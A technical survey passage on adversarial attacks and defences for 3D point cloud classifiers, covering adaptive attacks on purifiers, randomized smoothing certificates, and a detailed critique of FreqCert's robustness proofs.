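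Attackers have two tools for the most common obstacles. The first, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), is for cleaning steps that have no useful derivative. If g is the cleaning step and f is the classifier, the defended system computes f(g(P)). The attacker runs the real g forwards but uses the derivative of a simpler, similar function when computing the gradient. A purifier should return a cloud close to its input, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The attacker then computes the gradient at the cleaned cloud and applies it to the original points. In the rounding example, this immediately restores a usable direction.

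If g is random, the gradient from one run applies only to that run. For example, random sampling that keeps half the points gives the dropped points a gradient of zero, and the next run drops different points. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many runs. This is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Miao and colleagues used for printed objects. Averaging 30 independent runs reduces the random part of the gradient by a factor of √30, about 5.5.

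Neither tool is certain to find a perturbation that fools the classifier. Withstanding a careful adaptive attack is better evidence of robustness than withstanding a fixed attack, but a stronger attack could still defeat the defence.

### DUP-Net and GvG-PointNet++

Zhou and colleagues relied on statistical outlier removal (SOR) having no gradient, but *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* works around this by treating SOR as a mask. At each step, the attack finds the points that SOR would delete, sets them aside, and computes the gradient for the remaining points through the upsampling network and the classifier, which are both differentiable.

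The table shows DUP-Net's accuracy under targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks that take in more and more of the defence.

| Attack computed on | Accuracy of DUP-Net | Average l2 length |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet only | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PointNet and upsampler | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| PointNet, upsampler and SOR | 0.0% | 1.62 |

Small perturbations can also defeat DUP-Net, although the full adaptive attack needed about twice the displacement. The same paper ran PGD with a cap of 0.01 per coordinate, which limits the total length to 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55, and DUP-Net's accuracy fell to 5.4%. The perturbation in the second row was longer but left accuracy at 84.5%. PGD had the easier task, since any wrong category counted as success, but it also keeps changing the points after crossing the decision boundary, unlike the basic Carlini-Wagner attack. DUP-Net's original result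 was probably due more to the fragility of that attack's examples than to the size of their perturbations. The paper also reports that the upsampler is sensitive to small shifts of many points.

GvG-PointNet++ has a built-in step meant to detect perturbed regions. It uses each local region to predict the centre of the whole object, and discards the region's features if the prediction misses the true centre by more than a threshold, set to 0.08. Its developers tested it with PGD that raised only the classification loss. Discarded features pass no gradient back, so this attack had no gradient information about how to keep them in use.

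The 2020 paper describes two attacks that control the error in the predicted centres. One raises the classification loss while keeping this error small, so the network keeps using the perturbed features. The other raises only the error, which makes the network discard so many features that too few remain to classify the object. The table gives accuracy under two limits on the change to each coordinate and two limits on the total l2 change.

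| What the attack optimises | Cap 0.01 | Cap 0.05 | Budget 4.4 | Budget 17.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only (original test) | 30.6% | 5.4% | 25.2% | 15.4% |
| Classification loss, with small centre error | 20.1% | 2.2% | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Centre error only | 17.9% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 2.7% |

The last figure in the top row, 15.4% accuracy at a budget of 17.7, is a clear sign of masking. By the earlier estimate, a typical cloud has a total length of about 17.5, so this budget is enough to collapse a typical object into a single point at its centre. A network would have to give all collapsed objects the same answer, which would be right for only one category in 40. The original attack must therefore have missed perturbations within the budget that would have lowered accuracy further.

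According to the abstract, the success rate was 100% against both defences. For GvG-PointNet++, this holds only at the larger caps, and the attack failed on roughly a fifth of the objects at a cap of 0.01. The original attack had already reduced accuracy to 5.4% at a cap of 0.05, so this defence's weakness was clear without an adaptive attack.

### How much adversarial training retained

Adversarial training adds no cleaning step, so an ordinary PGD attack on the trained network already targets the whole defence. In the 2020 paper, PointNet was adversarially trained with three ways of pooling features over the points, then attacked with 200 PGD steps and perturbations capped at 0.05.

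| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |

PointNet's maximum may itself contribute to its vulnerability, at least after adversarial training. In this experiment, replacing it with a sum raised accuracy under attack by nine percentage points, but three quarters of the objects were still misclassified, so the maximum can be only part of the cause. The median did worst, which is surprising because medians usually resist outliers. This is possibly because each feature still depends on just one or two points, as it does with the maximum. The ranking of sum, maximum and median was the same on two other networks, DeepSets and DSS.

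The paper's own pooling method, DeepSym, sorts the values of each feature and passes the sorted list through learned layers. PointNet with DeepSym reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, 28.5 percentage points higher than PointNet with max pooling, without losing clean accuracy.

Sun and colleagues later questioned whether PGD is a fair test of adversarially trained point cloud networks. They used black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs. SPSA, for example, shifts the input slightly in random directions and estimates a gradient from the resulting changes in the loss. These attacks lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks to about 10%. A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, so where a black-box attack does better than PGD, the gradients PGD followed must have been misleading. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the architectures. DeepSym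 was not among the six they chose, so its 47.0% could reflect real robustness or, again, gradient masking.

### PointDP

PointDP, the purifier that Sun and colleagues propose, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic shapes in many small steps. It first mixes the suspect cloud P′ with random noise ε,

P* = √α · P′ + √(1 − α) · ε

where α sets how much of the cloud remains. It then removes the noise step by step. The mixing corresponds to 10 of the model's 200 steps, meant to be enough to drown the perturbation but not the object. Since point clouds have no texture to guide the reconstruction, the model also receives a summary z = e(P′) from an encoder network.

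Sun and colleagues designed one adaptive attack on the encoder's summary of the cloud, e(P). It searches for a small displacement Δ that makes e(P + Δ) as different as possible from e(P). The encoder processes the cloud before PointDP adds any noise, so the noise does not protect the summary, and a misleading summary could make the reconstruction resemble another object. The researchers ran the attack with two measures of difference and kept the lower accuracy. However, the attack does not take the classifier into account, so it may change the summary in ways that do not affect the predicted category. Adding the classification loss might make it stronger.

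The other adaptive attack sends the gradient back through the whole noise-removal process. Storing every step would take a lot of memory, so the attack solves a companion equation that recomputes the steps in reverse and updates the gradient at each one. The tests also used expectation over transformation (EOT) to handle the randomness, and included two black-box attacks that need no gradient.

PointDP's average accuracy of more than 75% was measured against fixed attacks, computed on the undefended classifiers. DGCNN had the highest accuracy, at 79.9%, and cleaning lowered accuracy on unattacked shapes by 4.9 points on average. From their strong and adaptive attacks, Sun and colleagues conclude that PointDP is significantly more robust than two earlier purifiers, IF-Defense and LPC, which they found vulnerable to stronger attacks. They report an average lead of 12.6 points over IF-Defense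 and 40.3 points over LPC.

Each of these tests gives an upper bound on PointDP's worst-case accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower the measured accuracy further. The PointDP paper instead describes them as showing lower-bound robustness. The adaptive and black-box tests use only 128 clouds because they require so much computation. A measured accuracy of 75% on 128 clouds has a 95% confidence interval of about 7.5 points either way.

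Later results for PointDP are much lower. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, where PointDP is the diffusion-based purifier, its accuracy over five attacks averaged 47.9% on PointNet, 46.9% on DGCNN and 61.5% on PCT. Its accuracy on DGCNN was only 13.5% under the shape-invariant attack. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the attacks took the purifier into account, so it is unclear whether this was an adaptive test. They used 5 diffusion steps instead of 10, 2,048 points instead of 1,024, and different attack settings, any of which could explain part of the gap.

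Other diffusion purifiers, such as Ada3Diff and *PCLD* (2024), need the same kind of test, because random noise and long chains of steps can both mask gradients. APC should be easier to attack. It is a small network that computes a correction for each point in a single pass of 0.002 seconds, so an attacker can compute gradients through it with little computation and treat the SOR step before it as a mask on the points. Jung and colleagues call untargeted white-box attacks the upper bound of attack strength, but their attacker has access only to the classifier, not to APC. Versions of APC trained on one kind of attack averaged 86.2% on ModelNet40 against that kind and 74.8% against other kinds, which suggests that APC's success depends partly on training with similar perturbations.

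### A low-pass filter with a fixed graph

For a low-pass filter, much of the adaptive attack can be worked out on paper. Suppose the filter keeps the lowest k frequencies of a graph that never changes. If the columns of Vₖ are those k patterns, the filter replaces the cloud P with FP, where

F = VₖVₖᵀ

The filter F is a projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. It is also linear, so it cannot mask gradients. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the filtered cloud, the gradient with respect to the original points is FG, so PGD can attack the filtered classifier as it would any other.

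A cloud of n points can move in 3n independent directions, and the filter F cancels 3(n − k) of them. With n = 1,024 and k = 100, it cancels 2,772 and leaves 300. The attacker can put the whole budget into those 300, and F then passes the perturbation on unchanged. AOF works under the same restriction, so the earlier calculation also applies here. To do the same damage, the displacement must be 1/√s times as long as without the filter, where s is the share of the gradient's energy in the kept band.

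In the row of three points, suppose the classifier errs if the middle point rises by h, and the filter removes the highest of the three frequencies. If the attacker lifts only the middle point by h, the filter reduces its rise to h/3. But if the attacker lifts all three points by h, the filter changes nothing and the classifier errs. The displacement needed therefore grows from h to √3 · h. This agrees with the factor of 1/√s, because a third of the energy from lifting the middle point alone is in the kept band.

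For a full-size network equally sensitive to all frequencies, keeping 100 of them again gives a factor of about 3.2. This gain is limited and assumes that the classifier stays the same. A classifier retrained on filtered shapes can use only the kept frequencies, so it may become more sensitive to them. If retraining doubled the gradient at those frequencies, the factor would fall to 1.6. Filtering can also move a clean shape closer to the decision boundary, which would reduce the gain further.

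The filter's value depends on how sensitive the retrained classifier is to changes in the frequencies the filter keeps, which Miao and colleagues' measurement would help assess. AOF could be used almost unchanged as an adaptive attack on a filter that keeps the lowest 100 frequencies.

A filter that weakens high frequencies without removing them, like the Gaussian one in LPF-Defense, does not block any direction of perturbation. If the filter multiplies a frequency component by 0.30, an attacker can compensate by making the perturbation in that component 3.3 times as large, provided the perturbation budget allows it.

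### What changes when the graph is recomputed

In practice the defender doesn't have the clean cloud and has to build the graph from the attacked one, as Li and colleagues do in PWaveP. The filter then depends on the points it filters, so the calculation above holds only approximately.

Every link in Li and colleagues' graph has the same weight, so the graph changes only when a point's neighbours change. Until then, a low-pass filter on the graph is exactly the fixed projection above. When a link switches, the filter changes abruptly, and with about 20,000 links, some probably switch at almost every step of an attack. As with SOR, the attacker can rebuild the graph on each forward pass and treat it as constant when computing the gradient. The abrupt changes may undo part of each step's progress, so the attack could need more or smaller steps.

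If the weights depend on distance, as in Miao and colleagues' graph, they change smoothly between switches, and the attacker can include that change in the gradient. The calculation is delicate, because the derivative of F contains terms of the form

(uⱼᵀ · dL · uᵢ) / (λᵢ − λⱼ)

for every kept pattern i and removed pattern j, where dL is the change in the Laplacian. These terms become very large when two eigenvalues on either side of the cut-off nearly coincide. PWaveP's normalised Laplacian has all its eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so 1,024 of them lie only about 0.002 apart on average. Large terms can make gradients erratic, which looks like robustness to PGD. They also mean that a small movement of the points can rotate the kept patterns a long way, and an attacker might exploit that.

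The attacker is also no longer confined to the same 3k directions. In the three-point example, moving the middle point halfway towards one end would make the filter let through 47% of a lift's energy instead of 33%. An attacker can therefore slide a point sideways, which might not change the classification by itself, to make the filter less effective against a second movement. An experiment could test whether recomputing the graph helps the defender or the attacker overall by attacking the same filter with the clean graph held fixed, then with the graph rebuilt at every step, and comparing the shortest successful displacements.

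### Adaptive tests of the frequency-based defences

The table covers the four frequency-based defences from the last two sections and FreqCert, which claims a proof of robustness.

| Defence | Adaptive test | A simple adaptive attack to try |
|---|---|---|
| LPF-Defense | None reported | PGD through the filter, with the SOR mask and grid assignments held fixed for each gradient |
| Low-pass training, proposed with GSDA++ | Unclear | PGD through the filter, or AOF on the retrained network |
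| FAT | None, since the tests cover only corruptions | PGD and AOF on the trained network, which has no cleaning step |
| PWaveP | None reported | PGD with the selected points and scales held fixed for each gradient |
| FreqCert | Claims a proof, which would cover adaptive attackers if valid | A search for misclassified clouds inside the certified radius |

The entry for low-pass training is unclear because Liu, Hu and Li may have recomputed their attacks on the retrained networks, which would make the test partly adaptive. A fully adaptive test would also include the filter in the gradient. Naderi and colleagues use the phrase "adaptive attacks" in their LPF-Defense paper, but they mean the examples used to train a rival defence.

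A defence that has not been tested against informed attackers may still work. Attacks designed for DUP-Net and GvG-PointNet++ broke both defences, but a low-pass filter has a modest advantage that neither had, because it removes some of the directions in which an attacker can perturb the input. LPF-Defense uses SOR with the same settings as the version of DUP-Net that the 2020 attack defeated, so SOR is unlikely to stop an informed attacker.

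LPF-Defense's spherical filter rebuilds each point in a fixed grid direction, so a small sideways shift changes nothing until the point jumps to another grid direction. Ordinary gradients therefore miss the effect of sideways movements, and testing with PGD without BPDA would probably make the defence look stronger than it is.

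## Proofs of robustness and whether they hold

A certificate for a point cloud is a radius R and a proof that the classifier gives the same answer for every displacement Δ of that cloud with ‖Δ‖ < R. The proof holds whatever method the attacker uses and however much the attacker knows about the defence, so it removes the doubt that remains after an adaptive attack fails. It does not cover longer displacements, and the certified answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a given radius, the share of test objects that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Worst-case accuracy at that radius lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack.

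Some methods determine exactly whether any perturbation within a given radius changes a classifier's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that nobody had made these methods work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (intermediate values). PointNet computes over a million in one layer, with 1,024 features for each of 1,024 points. Cohen and colleagues avoid this limit by certifying a modified classifier instead of the network itself.

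### Randomized smoothing

Their method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the cloud many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a vote. If f is the original network, the smoothed classifier g returns the category that f is most likely to give for P + E, where every coordinate of E is an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability of the winning category. The theorem guarantees that g gives the same answer for every displacement shorter than

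R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 0.23. That is longer than GSDA's average displacement on an undefended PointNet (0.17) and shorter than that of Xiang and colleagues' attack (0.30).

The proof looks for the classifier that would make the vote as fragile as possible. When the attacker moves the cloud by Δ, the noise keeps its shape but has a new centre. Among all classifiers that give the winning category with probability p at the old centre, the one that loses most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to Δ. The old centre lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from that boundary, so after the move the winner's probability is

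Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ )

In the example, a displacement of 0.2 lowers it from 99% to 63%, and it reaches 50% at 0.23. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well. The argument uses nothing about f except p, and Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

A more detailed formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), also uses q, the probability of the runner-up. It gives a larger radius when the other votes are split among several classes. With σ = 0.1, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.077, compared with 0.025 from the simpler formula.

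Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to that class, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. The table gives the results of these formulas for a cloud of 1,024 points.

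| σ | Average shift of a point | Typical length of the noise | R at p = 0.99 | Largest R with 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 5.5 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 11.1 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 27.7 | 1.16 | 1.91 |

The noise is about 24 times as long as the radius at p = 0.99 because random noise has only a small component in the attacker's direction. It also moves points much further than the typical gap between neighbours, which leaves hardly any fine detail for recognising objects. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on noisy examples. The theorem still applies to a network trained without noise, but p may be low or the winning category wrong.

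A larger σ gives a larger certified radius for the same p, but it also lowers p and overall accuracy. Certifying a budget of 1.25 would require σ of at least 0.33 even with a unanimous vote, and noise at that level moves points by an average of about half the object's radius.

### Smoothing point cloud classifiers

The theorem applies to point clouds if we treat the n × 3 coordinates as one long vector. Schuchardt and Günnemann state it this way in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) and note that earlier work on point clouds had already used Gaussian smoothing, either as a baseline or as a special case of a broader method.

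They also show how to enlarge the certified region without further sampling. The smoothed versions of PointNet and DGCNN ignore the order of the points, as the original networks do, so a prediction certified for every displacement shorter than R is also certified for any reordering of the displaced points. The certificate therefore covers swapping two distant points even when R is tiny.

The same reasoning applies to rotation if the classifier is built to ignore it. Schuchardt and Günnemann smoothed such classifiers with σ = 0.1, perturbed ModelNet40 clouds by a length of 0.1 and then rotated them. The plain certificate covered almost none of the clouds rotated by 2°. The average cloud in their tests had a length of 19.2, so a 2° rotation displaces it by about 0.5, which exceeds 0.32, the largest radius they could certify with 10,000 noisy copies. The certificate that accounts for rotation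 covered nearly as many clouds at 10° as at 0°.

In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) smoothed ordinary PointNet and DGCNN with σ = 0.2. Both kept more than 80% accuracy on ModelNet40, and DGCNN's certified accuracy was clearly higher than PointNet's.

### Certificates for altered points and for transformations

Other certificates limit how many points the attacker can alter, however far those points move. One is PointGuard, which Liu, Jia and Gong proposed in 2021. It classifies many small random subsets of the cloud and takes a vote. Suppose each subset has 16 of the cloud's 1,024 points and the attacker moves 20 points anywhere. About 73% of the subsets then contain none of the altered points. If the winning category originally had 80% of the votes, it keeps at least 53% and still wins.

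PointCert, from 2023, replaces the random subsets with a fixed hash function that assigns each point to one group, so its guarantee does not depend on sampling. A moved point can leave one group and enter another, so it can change at most two votes. Neither method helps when the attacker moves all 1,024 points slightly, as PGD usually does.

3DCertify and 3DeformRS instead certify robustness to transformations of the whole cloud, such as rotations up to a given angle. 3DCertify (Lorenz et al., 2021) computes a set containing every cloud the transformation can produce, then follows that set through the network layer by layer. If every result in the final set has the same category, no transformation in the range can change the classification. According to Schuchardt and colleagues, such specialised procedures for point clouds work only on PointNet. 3DeformRS (Pérez et al., 2022) applies randomized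 smoothing to the parameters of the transformation, for example by classifying the cloud at many random angles, so it is not tied to one network. A guarantee for all rotations up to 10° does not cover an attacker who shifts points individually.

### How FreqCert divides a cloud

FreqCert is the only one of these certificates that uses frequencies. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025; also at AAAI 2026) presents it as the first certificate for point clouds against continuous l2 perturbations, although Gaussian smoothing already provided one.

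FreqCert computes the cloud's GFT patterns and keeps the 128 with the lowest frequencies. It then gives each point a dominant frequency, which is the frequency of the pattern whose entry at that point has the largest square. In the row of three points from the first section, the squares at the middle point are 1/3, 0 and 2/3, so its dominant frequency is the third. At either end the squares are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, so the dominant frequency is the second.

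Next, FreqCert lays 32 overlapping bands over the 128 patterns, with centres at 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 126. A point with dominant frequency ν gets the following weight in the band centred at μ:

exp( −(ν − μ)² / (2 · 2.4²) )

A point with ν = 6 has weight 1 in the band centred at 6, 0.25 in the two adjacent bands and 0.004 in the next ones out. For each band, FreqCert samples a slice of 128 points, with probabilities proportional to their weights in that band, and passes it to the classifier as a separate small cloud. The final answer is the majority vote over the classifier's predictions for the 32 slices. Zhou, Wang and Chen train the classifier on slices made in the same way.

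FreqCert argues that a small perturbation should leave most points in their frequency bands, so most slices should keep their votes. The slices contain ordinary point coordinates. FreqCert uses frequencies only to choose which points go in each slice, and it does not remove any part of the perturbation.

### FreqCert's results and its smoothing baseline

Zhou, Wang and Chen report that FreqCert, using DGCNN on ModelNet40, has nonzero certified accuracy up to a total l2 displacement of about 0.12. For randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5, they report almost no certified accuracy at any radius and none beyond 0.02. Replacing DGCNN with PointNet changed FreqCert's certified accuracy by less than about two percentage points. Slices of 256 points gave higher certified accuracy at small radii but reached zero at about 0.08, while slices of 32 points stayed above zero until about 0.14.

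Smoothing with σ = 0.5 is a poor baseline. The noise moves points by an average of 0.80 on an object of radius 1 and has about twice the object's energy. Zhou, Wang and Chen describe this σ as a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but Schuchardt and colleagues used 0.2 and kept accuracy above 80%. With σ = 0.2, the winning category needs only 73% of the votes to certify a radius of 0.12. Many correctly classified objects probably meet that condition, so a suitable σ might well have reversed the comparison.

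Too much noise does not fully explain the baseline's failure either. A classifier that always output "airplane" would win every vote, and with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies it would certify all the airplanes to a radius of 1.9. The reported baseline does worse than this. The cause may have been too few noisy copies. With only ten, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of about 0.0015 at 99.9% confidence. Zhou, Wang and Chen report neither the number of copies nor whether they trained the base classifier on noise.

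FreqCert argues that smoothing is unsuitable for point clouds in principle, because small shifts can change which points are neighbours or trigger changes in preprocessing, which invalidates the guarantee. But Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any deterministic or random function of a fixed number of coordinates. That includes DGCNN, even when it recomputes its graph for every noisy copy, and a pipeline that removes outliers before classifying, provided the noise is added first. Abrupt changes in the graph may lower p, but the vote measures p with those changes included. DGCNN's higher certified accuracy in Schuchardt and colleagues' tests also shows that a changing graph need not be a handicap in practice. The theorem doesn't cover added or deleted points, but FreqCert's definition of robustness also fixes the number of points.

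Besides the certificate, Zhou, Wang and Chen tested FreqCert with attacks of total l2 length 1.25:

| Defence | Attack | PointNet | DGCNN | CurveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqCert | PGD | 78.9% | 74.8% | 70.5% |
| IF-Defense | PGD | 74.1% | 70.6% | 69.6% |
| DUP-Net | PGD | 74.8% | 68.6% | 69.2% |
| FreqCert | AdvPC | 69.4% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| IF-Defense | AdvPC | 69.3% | 64.7% | 57.9% |
| DUP-Net | AdvPC | 68.9% | 67.0% | 68.4% |

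FreqCert has the highest accuracy in every comparison, though its lead on PointNet under AdvPC is only 0.1 percentage points. The budget is about ten times the largest certified radius, so these results are evidence separate from the proof. They probably overstate robustness. DUP-Net has 74.8% accuracy on PointNet here, but the adaptive PGD attack of 2020 reduced it to 5.4% at a smaller budget, so the attacks in the table were probably not adapted to DUP-Net. Zhou, Wang and Chen do not say whether the attacks were adapted to FreqCert's slicing.

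It is unclear which ScanObjectNN variant the results on real scans come from. The paper's text names the hardest variant, but the results caption names the clean one, OBJ_ONLY. The stated split of 2,048 training and 881 test clouds does not match the size of the hardest variant, nor does it exactly match the number of original objects.

### Where FreqCert's proof fails

The AAAI-26 version of the paper states both theorems unchanged but refers readers to the extended version for the proofs, which appear only there. No correction or published reply seems to have appeared. The objections below come from working through the proofs rather than from a published critique.

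The first theorem gives a radius within which no point should change its dominant frequency:

R₁ = g_min · γ / (4√K)

K is the number of patterns kept, γ is the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues at index K, and g is a point's spectral margin, meant to measure how far its dominant frequency is from a change of band. The second theorem allows some points to switch, as long as they affect fewer than half the slices. If it allows s points to switch, its radius is

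R₂ = (γ√K / 8) · √(g₁² + … + gₛ₊₁²)

where g₁ to gₛ₊₁ are the smallest margins in the cloud.

Neither formula contains anything about the classifier. Zhou, Wang and Chen argue that every slice keeps its vote if it keeps the same points, but an attack can change a slice's vote by moving points within it.

A simple case shows that the theorems are false as stated. Suppose a classifier outputs "table" if the highest point it receives is below 0.90 and "desk" otherwise. Suppose also that a table has a flat top at height 0.8999 and that each slice includes a point from the top. Raising the whole cloud by 0.0002, a total displacement of 0.0064, changes no distance between points, so the graph, its patterns and the sampling probabilities stay the same. But all 32 slices switch from "table" to "desk". Placing the top closer to 0.90 makes the necessary displacement arbitrarily small, while R₁ and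 R₂ stay fixed.

A trained network may be far less sensitive than this classifier, but the proof would have to show that. Miao and colleagues' generalisation theorem for FAT at least states a limit on sensitivity as an assumption.

Moving a point can change the graph's eigenvectors, but Zhou, Wang and Chen hold them fixed in their proof. They calculate how the product of an eigenvector and a point's position changes when the point moves. That product is undefined, because an eigenvector has 1,024 entries and a position has three. The algorithm instead uses the eigenvector's entry at the point. This entry depends on positions only through the graph, so if the eigenvectors were fixed, no displacement could change a dominant frequency. The proof needs to bound how much the eigenvectors can change, but it leaves this change out.

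Close eigenvalues can make this change very large, as with the recomputed filter in the last section. Suppose two patterns have eigenvalues that differ by γ, and moving the points adds a coupling c between them to the Laplacian. If the rest of the matrix stays the same, the two patterns rotate into each other by ½ arctan(2c/γ). With c = 0.01, the angle is about 6° when γ = 0.1 and 32° when γ = 0.01.

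Symmetric objects can have a gap of zero. Four points at the corners of a square, each linked to its two neighbours by links of weight 1, have eigenvalues 0, 2, 2 and 4. For the repeated eigenvalue, two different pairs of patterns are equally valid:

- (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2
- (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

Moving one corner slightly outwards along its diagonal selects a pair close to the first, in which each corner has a clear dominant frequency. Stretching the square slightly into a rectangle selects the second pair, with which all four patterns have a squared entry of 1/4 at every corner, so no frequency dominates. Either change can be arbitrarily small. Round bottles and square tables have similar symmetries, so their dominant frequencies may depend on tiny details of how the points were sampled. The theorems use only the gap at index K, between the last pattern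 kept and the first discarded, and this gap does not limit how the kept patterns mix with one another.

**The margin measures the wrong distance.** The formula for g uses the distance from a point's dominant frequency to the nearest band centre, even when that is the centre of the point's own band. A point exactly at a centre therefore has a margin of 0, although it should be the most secure. If dominant frequencies are spread evenly over the 128 patterns, about 256 of the 1,024 points have margin 0. R₁ is then 0, and so is R₂, which uses at most the 16 smallest margins. Zhou, Wang and Chen must have computed their certified accuracies in some other way. In their text, they describe the distance to any other band, and excluding the point's own band from the formula would make every margin at least 2.

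Even with that change, the margin is a distance between positions in a list of patterns, and the proof converts it into a difference in energy. According to the proof, the squared entry of the dominant pattern exceeds that of every other pattern by at least gγ/(4√K). No such relation holds in general, because two patterns can have almost equal entries at a point wherever they are in the list.

**Two steps of the algebra are wrong.** To show that the dominant frequency survives a shift of length x, Zhou, Wang and Chen claim that 2x + x² is less than x/2 whenever x is below 1/4. This is false for every positive x; at x = 0.1, the left side is 0.21 and the right side is 0.05. Shrinking the radius would easily repair this error alone. The dominant frequency's energy can fall while a rival's rises, so the proof has to allow for the change twice, which would reduce the radius to a little less than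 a quarter of R₁.

The second error affects the reported results much more. According to the first theorem, a point with margin g is safe if it moves less than gγ/(4√K). To make s + 1 points switch, the attacker must exceed this threshold for each of them, so the total displacement must be at least

(γ / (4√K)) · √(g₁² + … + gₛ₊₁²)

In the proof of the second theorem, √K moves from the denominator to the numerator between one line and the next. As a result, R₂ is K/2 times as large as this expression, or 64 times at K = 128. If the certified accuracies come from R₂, as seems likely, correcting this factor alone would reduce the largest certified radius from 0.12 to about 0.002.

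The second theorem assumes that all slices originally vote for the same class, but it doesn't state this as a condition. With 32 slices, it allows 15 votes to change. If all 32 slices originally agreed, the winning class keeps 17 votes and the prediction is safe. If only 20 voted for that class, losing 15 would leave it with 5, and it could lose.

The count of affected slices is also too low. It multiplies the number of switching points by the largest number of slices in which any one point can appear, but a switching point can leave some slices and enter others. FreqCert also normalises the weights within each band, so changing one point's weight alters the sampling probabilities of all the others. Every weight is positive, so any point can appear in any slice and, strictly speaking, a single switching point could affect all 32 slices.

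The paper's certified accuracies are not proven lower bounds, although FreqCert's answers may well be stable for most objects within a displacement of 0.12.

### What a valid proof would need

The simplest valid certificate would apply randomized smoothing to FreqCert as a whole. This means adding noise to the cloud first, then treating the graph, the random slices and the 32 votes together as the function f. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds even when f is random, and it doesn't require the eigenvectors to be stable. This would take a lot of computation, since 100,000 noisy copies with 32 slices each require 3.2 million passes through the classifier for every object. Dividing the cloud into frequencies would also be worthwhile only if it gave a higher p than DGCNN alone at the same σ.

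Keeping FreqCert's direct approach would require a limit on how much the classifier's scores can change when points move. If no category's score changes by more than C‖Δ‖, and the winner in a slice leads by M, that slice keeps its vote for displacements shorter than M/(2C). Cohen and colleagues warn that such limits for a whole network tend to be very loose. Tracking sets of possible inputs through the layers can give tighter limits, but for point clouds that would probably mean using PointNet. The proof would then have to count the slices whose set of points cannot change and whose lead is large enough, and certify the prediction only if those slices form a majority by themselves.

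FreqCert would also need a more stable way to assign points. Instead of using each point's largest entry, it could sum the point's squared entries over a group of patterns. In the square of four points, the sum over the two patterns with eigenvalue 2 is 1/2 at every corner, whichever pair one chooses. Such sums change little under small movements if a wide gap separates the group's eigenvalues from the rest. With 1,024 eigenvalues there may be few wide gaps, so the bands would have to follow each object's gaps instead of having fixed centres. The random sampling would also need a rule, such as giving each point a fixed random number in advance, so that a change in one point's weight could not alter the selection of all the others.

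## Comparison with findings on images

Many of the ideas behind frequency-based work on point clouds come from earlier research on image classifiers. For example, Miao and colleagues compute a corruption's spectrum with essentially the same formula that *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) used for photographs. The image studies are larger, and some include controls that the point cloud studies lack.

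### Noise, fog and adversarial training

Yin and colleagues wanted to explain why training on noisy images improves robustness to some corruptions and reduces it for others. Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. For each corruption C, they averaged the spectrum of the change it makes, C(X) − X. The changes made by fog and contrast corruptions were concentrated at low frequencies. Random noise was spread evenly across the spectrum, so it is high-frequency only relative to natural images, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies.

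The table shows accuracy for some of these corruptions. Here the mean corruption error (mCE) is relative to the ordinarily trained image network.

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Contrast | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 72.7% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 1.00 |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 79.1% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 0.98 |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 1.08 |
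| With a low-pass filter in front | 92.4% | 74.5% | 89.3% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 0.89 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 88.4% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 0.64 |

Training with noise raised accuracy by 25 percentage points under shot noise but lowered it by 18 points under fog and 25 under contrast changes. Adversarial training had a similar effect under noise and fog. It lowered accuracy by 5 points under contrast changes, less than the 9 points on clean images, so the evidence for a trade-off is stronger for noise training.

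To test sensitivity directly, Yin and colleagues added one Fourier pattern at a time to the test images, each with the same l2 norm, and recorded the error rate. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise or adversarial examples greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies and slightly increased them at the very lowest.

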